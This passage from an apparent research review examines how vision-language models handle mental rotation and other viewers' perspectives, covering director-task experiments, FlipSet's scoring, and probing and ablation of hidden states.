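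s = k + (1 − k)/4

and so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. On the full task, a model that falls back on the camera's view gets no lucky guesses, so its score should be close to k and not to s. The paper's two main examples fit this well:

| | Rotation alone | Rotation, corrected for guessing | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.5% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 51.4% | 35.2% | 31.0% |

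Both models always recognised that the views differed, so they could have been rotating roughly as many strings on the full task as on the rotation task. Their lower scores on the full task can therefore be explained without any special difficulty in combining skills. Across the 24 models, scores on the two tasks were also strongly correlated (0.746), as expected if rotation is the main limit.

The results still support a weaker version of the paper's claim, which is that the models either did not know that the monkey's view differs from the camera's or did not use that fact. A model that knows the views differ should rule out the camera's string. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B had done that whenever it could not rotate the string, and guessed among the other three choices, it would have scored about 56 percent. Even a model that could not rotate anything would have scored 33 percent this way. The models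 may not have known that the views differ even if they passed the simpler task, because every picture has the same arrangement and a model that always answered "different" would presumably have passed.

Other evidence suggests that models can have information about another viewer and fail to use it. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) cites an experiment in which first asking what the other person could see raised correct moves from 12.0 to 59.3 percent.

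### An upright card or a flat one

FlipSet's description of the scene does not match its scoring. According to the paper, the card stands upright on the floor, with the camera facing its front and the monkey facing its back. If the card were an ordinary printed one, the monkey would see blank paper. If it were thin enough for the print to show through, the monkey would see a mirror image, in which a d looks like a b.

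The scoring instead rotates the whole string 180 degrees in its own plane, so a d becomes a p. The monkey would see this if the card lay flat on the floor between it and the camera.

If the description is accurate, the answer marked as correct is usually wrong, and a model that understood the scene would lose points. In one of the paper's examples, the card reads "q", and DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat reasons that it will look like a p from the opposite side. That is right for a mirror image seen through the card, but FlipSet counts it as an error because the expected answer is b. The problem does not affect a few strings, such as 81, because the mirror image and the expected answer are both 18.

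Mirror images cannot account for most of the errors, however. They would normally fall under the choice that resembles the correct answer, which made up only 8.29 percent of responses. Counting all of those responses as correct would raise average accuracy to about 17 percent, still below chance. The preference for the camera's view is harder to interpret because, if the monkey sees a blank card, none of the four choices is right, and a model might reasonably pick the string printed on the card.

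The rotation task remains valid, because a string turned by 180 degrees in its plane looks the same wherever the monkey sits. But part of the gap between that task and the full one could arise because models reason about an upright card. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* avoids this problem by leaving out the second viewer and asking what a picture would show after the same 180-degree turn.

### Newer models and targeted training

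Newer models still do much better from the camera's position than from any other. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the latter at two levels of reasoning effort. The models scored 80 to 84 percent on questions about the camera's view, 43 to 56 percent on questions from the position of someone or something in the picture, and 46 to 53 percent on questions about an imagined viewer. The three sets contain different questions, which may explain part of the gap. More reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5's score for viewers in the picture by about six points but lowered it for imagined viewers by about four.

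The results also depend on the benchmark. On another test, in which models judge where objects lie from a person's viewpoint, the stronger version of GPT-5.6 got 77 percent right, while Claude Sonnet 5 got 51 to 60 percent.

Some of the remaining errors are on questions that people find easy. *MaRiO* (2026) compares people with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 81 questions about scenes with several viewers. On 60 of these, every human evaluator was correct, but the model missed 19. It was somewhat less accurate on the 21 questions that at least one person got wrong, answering 11 correctly (52 percent, against 68 percent on the other 60), but the sample is too small to tell much about whether people and the model share the same difficulties.

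Training can remove much of the egocentric bias. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) tested an extreme case, the small open model LLaVA-1.5-13B. It got every left-right question right when the person's view agreed with the camera's and every one wrong when the views were opposed. After they trained it to use special tokens that record the position of a person's shoulders and hips and the direction the body faces, it got 95 to 100 percent of the questions with opposed views right. The test was small enough that scores moved in steps of ten percentage points.

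A model could achieve this success without simulating the other view. Leonard and Murray classed every picture as either aligned or opposed, so a model could pass by learning to tell which it was and swapping left and right when the views were opposed. Results on ordinary photographs suggest that the trained model may have swapped too often. After training, its accuracy rose from 14 to about 85 percent on photographs with opposed views but fell from 83 to 58 percent on those with aligned views, although there were few aligned photographs.

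Xiao and colleagues trained a newer open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to mark the other viewer's front, left and up directions. A program draws these as axes on the picture and returns it to the model, which then answers. Accuracy rose from 47 to 54 percent for viewers in the picture and from 45 to 56 percent for imagined viewers, but fell from 80 to 74 percent for the camera's own view.

Xiao and colleagues rotated the axes shown to the model by 90 degrees to test whether it used them. Overall accuracy fell only from 58 to 54 percent. It fell more for imagined viewers, by about eight points, perhaps because the picture contains no body whose direction the model could use instead. If the model had relied mainly on the axes, rotating them should have made most of its left-right answers wrong, so it probably got much of its directional information from the rest of the picture.

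## Whether models use another's viewpoint without being asked

Most perspective-taking tests include an explicit question about what someone else sees. People rarely get such a prompt in conversation. A speaker who asks for "the small cup" expects the listener to notice that the speaker can't see one of the cups. The director task measures whether the listener notices this.

### The hidden candle

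In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated two people on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots. One, the director, secretly worked for the experimenters and told the other, the participant, which objects to move. A few slots were closed on the director's side, so he couldn't see what was in them. In one arrangement the participant could see three candles, the smallest in a closed slot. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see.

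The 20 participants had swapped roles with the director for a practice round, so they knew what the other side looked like, but they still reached for the hidden object on 23 percent of these trials and usually moved it. They never reached for that slot when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the hidden object, on average, more than half a second before they looked at the one the director meant. In a second experiment, 40 people put the objects in the closed slots themselves and still reached for them 20 percent of the time. Keysar and colleagues infer that listeners sometimes start from their own view and then correct it.

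Children are less likely than adults to take a speaker's viewpoint into account when following instructions. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which children with an average age of six reached for an object hidden from the director, the person giving instructions, 52 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for adults. In *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) gave a computer version of the task to 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. During practice, all of them could name an object that the director could not see, but many then failed to use this knowledge when following his instructions. From these results, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the gap between knowing what the director can see and using that knowledge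 was 72 percentage points at ages 7 to 9, 59 points at ages 14 to 17 and 44 points in adults.

Adults' error rates also depend heavily on the instructions. In *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020), students told to take the director's perspective into account chose the hidden object 56 percent of the time. The error rate was 5 percent in another group, who also heard one worked example explaining that the director could not mean the shortest torch, because it was hidden, and must mean the next shortest. A second experiment tested the two halves of the example separately. Pointing out which object the director must mean reduced errors, but warning people not to rely on their own view had no reliable effect.

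Wang and colleagues distinguish between working out another person's view, remembering it and using it. In the director task, the closed slots stay in sight, so participants have little to remember and can easily work out what the director can't see. They conclude that adults' mistakes come mostly from failing to use what they know.

### Pictures, text and two points of view

Prunty and colleagues adapted the task for the four OpenAI models they tested on the Rotating Figure Task. They generated 8,000 pictures of a 4 × 4 grid of objects with the director standing behind it, and a text version of each grid. The model had to name the cell holding the requested object. On some trials, an object hidden from the director fitted the description better than the correct one. For example, the director might ask for "the smallest star" when a smaller star was in a blocked cell.

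Other requests identified an object by its position. "Topmost" means the same from both sides of the grid, but the director's "leftmost" is the model's "rightmost". A model could answer correctly by always swapping left and right, so Prunty and colleagues added either "from my point of view" or "from your point of view" to the request. With "your", the model's own left is correct and swapping gives the wrong answer.

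The table shows percent accuracy on position requests made from the director's point of view, averaged over pictures and text. The two hidden-object columns average over both kinds of position word, and the other two average over trials with and without a hidden competitor.

| Model | No hidden competitor | Hidden competitor | "Topmost" or "bottommost" | "Leftmost" or "rightmost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
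| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 8 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 13 | 35 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 17 | 76 | 11 |
| o3 | 97 | 37 | 85 | 77 |

The best model, o3, handled left and right well but was badly misled by hidden objects. o4-mini had the opposite weakness, which is more surprising because on the Rotating Figure Task it was right 80 percent of the time when asked directly whether a symbol was on the left or right of a person facing the opposite way. Here, where it had to apply the same reversal while following a request, it scored 11 percent. Evidently, a model that can answer a direct question about someone's viewpoint won't necessarily use that viewpoint in another task.

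The text version labels each hidden cell as blocked, so a model can read off what the director cannot see. Accuracy was higher with text than with pictures, but the pattern of errors was similar, so difficulty interpreting the pictures cannot fully explain the errors.

### Nine newer models

Zhang and colleagues distinguished more directly between knowing another's viewpoint and using it. Their pictures show three coloured blocks on a table, a director on the far side and an opaque partition that hides one block from the director. If the partition hides the largest block and the director says "move the largest block to the right", the model should choose the medium one.

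Each model got three separate prompts about each scene. The first asked which blocks the director could see, the second asked only which block to move, and the third asked both questions in that order. Across nine models, 71.3 percent of answers to the first prompt were correct. On the second, the models chose the correct block only 12.0 percent of the time and the hidden block 77.8 percent of the time. On the third, they chose the correct block 59.3 percent of the time.

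The averages conceal large differences. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 12 scenes:

| Model | What can the director see? | Which block to move? | Which block to move, after the visibility question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
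| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct moves in the middle column. The other eight models together got one of 96 right. Twelve scenes is a small sample, and showing each scene to each model three times doesn't add the information that new scenes would. A model that could solve three quarters of such scenes would still get all 12 right about 3 percent of the time.

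Zhang and colleagues retested seven of the models with the partition removed, or with the director on the model's own side of the table, so that the largest block in view became the right answer. All seven got at least 11 of 12 right, so the near-zero scores are not due to trouble with the blocks or the word "largest".

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as erring like children rather than adults, partly because the average gap between knowing what the director could see and using that knowledge unprompted was 59 points. That comparison is weak. Kimi K2.6 never moved the right block unprompted, and its gap was 42 points, close to the adult figure, only because it was often wrong about what the director could see. Human error rates also range from 5 to 56 percent depending on the wording of the instructions, so there is no single adult score to compare with.

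### When the question makes things worse

The improvement after the visibility question suggests that some models can work out the director's view but don't do so until asked. Three of the same researchers and their colleagues then found the opposite effect in October 2026. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* describes 160 new scenes with numbered blocks, in which the partition always hides the largest block. The model is told that the director says "move the largest block" and is asked which number it will move. The two versions of the prompt differ only in whether they include the visibility question, and each model answered each version 800 times.

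Without the question, five of the six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7 percent of replies. With it, all six chose that block more often, by between 12 and 88 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, rose by 17 points, while Grok 4.6 and another open model showed no clear change. The models mostly reported correctly what the director could see, but then chose a block that the director could not see.

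The researchers think the extra question changes how models interpret the request. Once a model has answered a question about the director's view, it may treat "which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. Similarly, survey respondents who are asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole answer the second question as if it excluded the relationship.

Several variations support this explanation. Replacing the visibility question with one about the number of blocks changed the choices of five GPT models by at most about five points, so answering just any question first is not enough. When the second question was "which number does the director mean?", the visibility question raised hidden-block choices by no more than four points in the three GPT models tested both ways. Asking which block the director "wants you to move" also reduced errors in all six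 GPT models, by 12 to 76 points.

Qwen3.8-27B also returned its chain of thought. With the visibility question, it chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those cases it reasoned that the director could not see the block. Without the question, it chose the hidden block 199 times, and in 114 of those cases it reasoned as if the director could see it. As far as the written reasoning can be trusted, the model made most of its errors without the question because it misjudged what the director could see, and most of its errors with the question despite judging this correctly.

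The second mistake nearly disappeared when a sentence added to the prompt stated that the director was unaware of any hidden block and could therefore only be talking about visible ones. Fewer than 1 percent of replies then gave a correct report but chose the hidden block. Wang and colleagues' worked example, which also spelled out what the director's words could refer to, had much the same effect on people. The models still made other errors. The six GPT models chose the right block in 53 to 96 percent of replies, and in most of their remaining mistakes they chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it.

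Nobody yet knows why the visibility question helped in August and hurt in October. The effect also reversed for GPT-5.5, which was tested in both experiments. The scenes, labels and wording all differed between the two, and the models reasoned before answering only in October.

### Unable, or able but unprompted

A model may make a wrong move because it cannot work out the other view, or because it can but does not do so unless asked. The first explanation fits Kimi K2.6 fairly well, as it listed the visible blocks correctly in only five of 12 scenes. The second fits Gemini 3.5 Flash, which listed them correctly in ten scenes but made no correct moves, then got a perfect score when the visibility question came first.

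The October results raise the possibility that the model uses its own view because it has understood the request differently, which the August design could not detect. That reading is not absurd, since a director might know about a block that is out of sight, having put it there earlier. Keysar and colleagues ruled it out by giving their director a picture in which the same slots were blocked, and by making clear that only objects both people could see were part of the game. The October prompt, without its added sentence, did not rule it out.

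This explanation fits Prunty and colleagues' results less well. In one set of instructions printed in their paper, the director asks for an item "that they can see". If the models received that text, they had been told what the request could refer to and still often chose wrongly. However, these models were older, and the grids they were shown held many more objects.

### Why a blocked view does not test rotation

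None of the tasks with hidden blocks requires a model to rotate anything. Whether the director can see a block is a Level 1 question, which the model can answer by checking the director's line of sight. The largest visible block is the largest from every side of the table, so the model never has to work out how the scene looks to the director.

A model could even follow a rule to ignore blocked cells without working out the line of sight. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task…*, gave people such a rule with no director present, and they chose the wrong object on 5 percent of requests such as "the smallest blue ball". People who had to consider what a director could see were wrong 21 percent of the time. A third group, who had to judge how objects looked to the director through a red filter, a Level 2 problem, were wrong 17 percent of the time, which was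 not reliably different from the second group. Error rates on the director task are therefore a poor measure of how hard the other view is to derive.

Left-right requests do involve Level 2 perspective-taking, but the director always stands directly opposite. Because the requests use both "my" and "your", a model that always swaps left and right will get some wrong. A model can still answer correctly by swapping left and right for "my" and keeping its own for "your", and o3 may have done only that.

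The task therefore gives no direct evidence for or against simulation. A model can pass without transforming its representation of the scene, as Gemini 3.0 Pro may have done, and a model able to transform it could fail because it did not do so. A better test would use blocks on a table, with the director standing at 60 or 120 degrees to the camera and asking for "the block on my left". At those angles, swapping left and right is not enough to identify the block.

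## Rotation information inside networks that process images

A network that fails a rotation test may lack information about how an object is turned, or it may have the information and not use it. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's hidden states. If the probe can predict how far an object has turned, the hidden states contain that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the network's answers change too.

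### Mirror images in the middle layers

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) examined four families of vision encoder, each in three sizes. Google's ViT was trained to name the object in a picture, and CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without labels to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

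For each task, Mason and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs of pictures, which showed strings of characters, fruit on a table, or figures made from five to nine cubes. Half the pairs showed the same thing from two angles, and half showed a thing and its mirror image. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and averaged the vectors for all the patches of a picture at a given layer. They then trained a classifier on pairs of these averages. It used the same small network to reduce each average to 128 numbers, then classified the pair as "same" or "mirror" from the differences between the two sets of numbers.

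Accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end. When the camera stayed at the same height for both views of a cube figure, every encoder beat chance at some layer. When the height could change too, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, around layer 18. A masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of pictures, failed at every layer.

The final layers may lose this information because of the encoders' training. ViT and both DINO versions had to produce the same label or a similar output when a training picture was randomly mirrored. A mirrored picture of a cube figure shows the mirror-image figure, so this training pushes the encoder to treat the two alike. Mirroring can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 kept the information in its last layer on the easier tasks, while CLIP, whose training altered pictures little beyond cropping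 them, mostly lost it for cubes and fruit.

The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because averaging discards the position of each patch. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a pedestrian or bicycle was heading left or right, nearly a mirror-image distinction. The probes failed on averages over the whole picture but sometimes succeeded when the left and right parts were averaged separately, especially if the object was close. Averaging might likewise have removed information that the masked autoencoder's vectors contain.

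### What the trained classifier contributes

A classifier's success shows that the vectors contain the information it needs, but does not show that the encoder rotated anything. An encoder processes each picture separately, so it cannot turn one object to match the other. It could in principle turn every object to a standard orientation, but then its vectors would not vary with the object's angle, and in the best layers they do.

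However, the classifier learned from about 16,000 labelled pairs each time. It could solve the task without any rotation by converting each vector into a code that changes under reflection but not under rotation.

The classifier may also have benefited from seeing the same shapes in training and testing. Mason and colleagues describe splitting the pairs between the two sets, not the shapes, and five to nine cubes can form only a limited number of figures. Khazoum and colleagues' paired encoders were nearly perfect on familiar figures but at chance on new ones turned in depth. Mason and colleagues' results therefore don't establish that their classifier could judge a shape it had never seen.

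### A ring of hidden states

Mason and colleagues also turned a single cube figure through a full circle in small steps. They plotted the hidden states of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models along the two directions in which they varied most. The states had no clear order at layer 3, but by layer 16 they formed a smooth ring with neighbouring angles side by side. They interpret the ring as a sign of equivariance.

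The ring shows that the later layer arranges views of this figure by angle. A closed loop is expected from any encoder that responds smoothly to small changes, because a full turn brings back the first picture. Equivariance also requires the same operation to work for every object, which one figure is not enough to establish.

*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports a more direct test on DINOv2, which fits a single matrix to convert the vector for each picture into the vector for the turned version. R² measures the fit. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. When the matrix had to preserve lengths and angles, as a rotation does, R² was between 0.17 and 0.31 for turns in the picture plane and between −0.25 and 0.02 for turns in depth. Without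 that restriction, R² rose to about 0.43 to 0.45 in the plane and 0.27 to 0.36 in depth.

These results are evidence against a simple, general rotation operation in DINOv2, although a more complicated one could still exist. Some of the difficulty with turns in depth is unavoidable because they bring new faces of the object into view, and no operation on the first picture's vector can fully recover what that picture did not show.

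### A comparison with human response times

Mason and colleagues report that the encoders become less accurate as rotations get harder, in a way that mirrors human response times. This comparison is weak because Shepard and Metzler's participants took longer on harder rotations but rarely made mistakes.

Another difference is that Shepard and Metzler varied the angle between two views, while Mason and colleagues varied the camera height. In their easiest cube task, the figure could already turn by any amount about a vertical axis. The harder versions also let the camera height change by increasing amounts, which exposes different faces. With the fruit, accuracy fell as the camera moved down from directly overhead and objects began to hide one another. A closer comparison would keep the camera height fixed and plot accuracy against the size of the turn. Even then, a fall in accuracy could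 come from view-matching.

### Information that models leave unused

In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested the common suggestion that vision-language models fail to judge orientation because their encoders discard it. They rotated pictures, or objects within them, in the picture plane in one-degree steps, and trained linear probes to estimate the angle itself from the encoders' vectors. The probes' average error was below three degrees. But when asked directly about a rotated picture of a dog, LLaVA-OneVision output "90" for 149 of 180 versions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 142.

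The three-degree figure overstates how well the encoders represent orientation in general. Gopinath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each picture, using 80 percent of its rotated versions, and tested it on the rest. Most test versions were within a degree or so of a training version, so a probe can do well by interpolating between nearly identical pictures. For pictures with an object pasted onto a background, the estimates became almost random when the background turned substantially.

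Gopinath and colleagues also looked for where the vectors hold the angle. They replaced numbers in one version's vector with those from another version's until the probe's output matched the second version's angle. For LLaVA-OneVision this took at least 540,000 numbers, about 16 percent of the total. They suggest that information spread this widely may be hard for a language model to use. But the method may exaggerate the spread, because this kind of probe has small weights and so tends to rely a little on many numbers.

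Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark asked how far household objects had turned in depth, avoided the problem of familiar pictures by testing probes on objects left out of training. They examined the last hidden state before the answer, from which a model's output layer scores possible next words. The probe and the output layer thus worked from exactly the same vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Wang and colleagues report these probe scores for three open models:

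| Question | Probe score | Difference from the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 100 | Small |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 15.4 to 31.5 | Probe ahead by 17.3 to 19.2 |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 13.0 to 15.7 | 0.4 to 1.4 |

The second row is the clearest evidence of information that did not reach the models' answers. The vector that produced those answers contained a rough estimate of the turn. For exact angles, the probe did little better than the models, so much of the problem there is that the vector holds poor information about the angle. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the models had none. Its advantage remained when Wang and colleagues trained the probes on a different dataset, so familiarity with the benchmark's pictures does not explain it.

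Wang and colleagues then tried giving the models this information in words. They trained a decoder on other objects to read an early layer of each model's vision encoder and classify the turn as small, medium or large. A program added the result to the prompt. Average scores over the benchmark's eight tasks changed as follows, in percent:

| Model | No cue | Cue from another example | Decoded cue | Correct cue |
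|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.3 | 38.7 | 54.9 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.0 | 42.9 | 50.9 | 59.6 |

Cues from the wrong example did not help, so the benefit came from the cues' content and not just from the extra text. The encoder's vectors contain enough information for better answers, and the language model can use it once it appears in words. But the decoder compares the two views, so the improvement does not show that the model would compare them by itself. Even with correct cues, scores stayed well below the human average of 81.8 percent.

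### Removing an angle direction

Ablation can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. *Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?* applies ablation to LLaVA-1.5-7B on a same-or-mirror task with three-dimensional objects.

The study measured the model's decision margin, or how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. The margin varied systematically with the angle between the views when the second object was a rotated version of the first, but much less when it was a mirror image. The researchers then found a direction in the middle layers' hidden states along which activity varied with both the angle and the model's behaviour.

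Removing a direction is simple geometry. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which uses the technique to study the language a model writes in, defines it as follows. If h is a hidden state, μ the average hidden state and d a vector of length one in the chosen direction, the new state is

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

The part in brackets measures how far h lies from the average along d. The formula subtracts that distance without changing the components of h at right angles to d. For example, if h = (3, 2), μ = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0), the state lies 2 units from the average along d, so h′ = (1, 2). Subtracting half the distance gives (2, 2), a weaker ablation.

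In LLaVA, stronger ablations flattened the relation between angle and margin more. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the intervention changed the model's behaviour. Measuring how specific the effect is requires a comparison with random directions, since any large disturbance might disrupt a model. *Steering the Language Axis* controls for this with random changes of the same size.

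The ablation could have flattened the curve without removing a rotation process. Suppose the model matches views, and the direction encodes how different the two pictures look. Two views of the same object look less alike as the angle between them grows, so the margin would change with angle. A mirror image looks different even at zero rotation, so its curve would be flatter even before the ablation. Removing the direction would then flatten the curve for rotated objects, as the study found.

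If the direction belonged to a process that compensates for the turn, removing the direction could instead make performance depend more on angle. The model would still recognise objects in the same orientation but would have more trouble at large angles. A complete loss of the ability to compare objects would also flatten the curve of accuracy against angle, so researchers would need accuracy at each angle to distinguish these cases. The study claims only that LLaVA has structured spatial processing that researchers can intervene on, not that it has human-like mental rotation.

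### Reading a turned string without predicting it

Even a model that uses angle information to compare two pictures might be unable to work out a view it has not seen. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* tests the two abilities separately with a benchmark called RotOutBench. In its more controlled part, a model sees a picture of a string made from the characters b, d, p, q, 6 and 9 and has to say what the string would be after a 180-degree rotation. As in FlipSet's scoring, the order reverses and each character turns upside down, so "6b" becomes "q9".

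The benchmark has 342 strings of one to five characters. The models also read the original and rotated pictures directly, to check that both were legible. Six of the nine models read both kinds with over 90 percent accuracy. In a further control, *Readable Yet Unpredictable* gives the string as typed text in place of a picture. The table shows percent accuracy for the six models that read well:

| Model | Reads original picture | Reads rotated picture | Predicts rotation from picture | Predicts rotation from text |
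|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.8 | 99.1 | 2.0 | Not tested |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 | 3.2 |

Even the few correct predictions may not reflect rotation. Six of the two-character strings, such as "69" and "bq", look the same after a half-turn, so a model that always copied the original would score at least 1.8 percent. Only MiniCPM-V-4.5, with 21 correct answers out of 342, scored clearly higher.

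The high scores for reading rotated pictures also don't show skill with rotated text. The six characters turn into one another when rotated, so the rotated picture of "6b" is a picture of "q9". The comparison does rule out illegible pictures as the cause of the failure.

Rewording the question made little difference. Even when the prompt explained that the order reverses and each character appears upside down, no model exceeded 3.3 percent. In the examples of errors on "6b", most answers were "b6", which reverses the order without turning the characters, or "6b", which copies the string. Reversing the order is a text operation that needs no information about the characters' shapes.

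The models also failed in the text-only control, where the strings were typed, which counts against a purely visual explanation. The failures on pictures and text could still have different causes. A model given typed text has to know that an upside-down b is a q, and these models could not apply that rule. A model given a picture has the shape and could rotate its representation of it instead, but these models could not do that either.

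That conclusion applies to small open models answering immediately, because the prompts asked only for the string. Larger models may do better, especially if they can write out each step. Two larger models in the FlipSet study answered about half the questions in a similar rotation task correctly, although they had four answers to choose from.

RotOutBench also includes 68 pairs of pictures whose meaning changes when they are upside down. On these, the nine models identified the rotated picture 41 to 59 percent of the time when they saw it, but only 9 to 26 percent of the time when they had to predict it. When they chose the rotated version from four pictures, they scored between 18 and 26 percent, which is about chance. The models therefore have difficulty with rotation even when matching pictures they can see.

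### Hidden states during a failed prediction

To find out where the prediction goes wrong, the researchers examined Qwen3.5-VL-9B. They took the hidden state from which the model starts its answer, while it was predicting a rotated string from the original picture. At each layer, they measured how closely this state pointed in the same direction as the states from three other tasks:

- reading the rotated picture
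- reading the rotated picture after a sentence explaining that it had already been rotated
- predicting the rotated string from typed text

The state was closest to the one from the second task. The researchers conclude that the model's state partly approaches the one it would have if it were reading the rotated picture.

A simpler explanation is that the states are similar because the inputs are similar, which could happen even if the model has made no progress towards the rotated string. The second task, like the prediction task, has both a picture and wording about a 180-degree rotation, while the first lacks the wording and the third lacks the picture. A useful control would pair the sentence about rotation with the original picture, or with a different rotated string. If the prediction state were just as close to those, its similarity to the second task would not be evidence of rotation.

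The researchers also applied the model's output layer to the hidden state at every layer, to see whether the rotated string or the original scored higher. In the late layers, the scores shifted towards the original. The rotated string did not consistently score higher for a majority of examples at any stage. Scores from earlier layers are only a rough guide, because training fits the output layer to the final hidden state.

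During prediction, the model also gave less attention to the picture and more to the instructions than it did while reading. Attention here means the weight a layer gives to each part of the input when combining information. The researchers note that lower weights do not prove that the model did not use the picture.

The late shift towards the original string is the better supported of the two main findings, and it is consistent with the model's tendency to copy. The evidence that the model first represented a rotated string is weaker. If it did not, the late shift can hardly be a reversion from a rotated reading. The researchers present the analysis as a case study of one model and do not claim that others work the same way.

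### Shifting the encoded angle

A decisive experiment would change the angle in a model's hidden states by a known amount and check whether the answer changed to match. Suppose that a layer represents an object's angle θ as a position on a ring, as the DINO plots suggest. Its hidden state could then be written as

h = h₀ + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, r is the size of the ring, and h₀ is everything else in the state. The experimenter replaces θ with θ + δ and leaves the rest unchanged. If a model sees an object that has turned by 30 degrees and δ is 60 degrees, it should now report a turn of 90 degrees. With a δ of 90, it should report 120. Its answer to what the object is should stay the same, and an equally large change in an unrelated direction should have no such effect. The ring should also come from different objects than those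 in the test.

Researchers have done similar experiments with position. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, influenced what models reported about a scene by changing only the part of the hidden states that encodes location. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted an object's encoded position in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by four different amounts. The model's internal estimate of the position moved in the intended direction 90 percent of the time. At the largest shifts, it moved about 82 times as far as it did after equally large changes in a control direction. Because this experiment measured an internal estimate, a similar test of rotation would also need to check the model's answer.

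Correctly answering how far an object has turned would show that a model uses its encoded angle, but not that it can turn an object internally. Testing that would require a prediction task, such as showing the model an object at 30 degrees and asking how it would look after turning another 60. If the model simulates the turn, a later hidden state should represent the object at 90 degrees, and adding 20 degrees to the encoded angle before the turn should make the model choose the view at 110 degrees. If it simulates the turn in steps, hidden states should also represent the angles in between.

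Researchers therefore most need to look in the hidden states for the orientation after the turn. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that, in problems given only in words, probes easily recovered the direction and size of each turn but recovered the resulting orientation much less easily.

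## Rotation and viewpoint problems given in words alone

A model given a rotation problem only in words has no views to match. It can reason symbolically, for instance by adding up angles, or it can build a spatial representation from the description and transform that. Psychologists think people often do the second. *SpatialText* (2026) cites a theory that understanding a description produces a mental layout that a person can consider from any viewpoint.

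Models can also take shortcuts when a problem is given in words. *SpatialText* reports that language models could retrieve stated facts about a room and reason within a fixed frame of reference, but failed badly when they had to convert directions to someone's viewpoint. Some errors followed spatial associations that are common in text, regardless of the room's layout.

The language of the problem can also affect scores. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 1.9 percent of the rotation problems in English, none in Spanish and 26.9 percent in Korean. A model that converted every description into the same spatial layout should not vary this much. But some of the low scores probably have little to do with spatial reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed none of the true-or-false rotation questions in seven of the eight languages. Guessing would pass about half, so many of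 its answers may have been in the wrong format.

### An umbrella from a D and a J

In 1989, Finke, Pinker and Farah introduced puzzles in which a person combines shapes mentally and identifies the result. For example, a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, with a capital J attached to the middle of its lower edge, looks like an umbrella. Many psychologists took such puzzles to require a picture in the mind, because the object becomes recognisable only once the parts are together.

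In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models 60 such puzzles, 12 from the 1989 study and 48 new, each with two to four steps. In one new puzzle, two lowercase o's touch side by side, with a third on top and a v below. The resulting shape could be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream.

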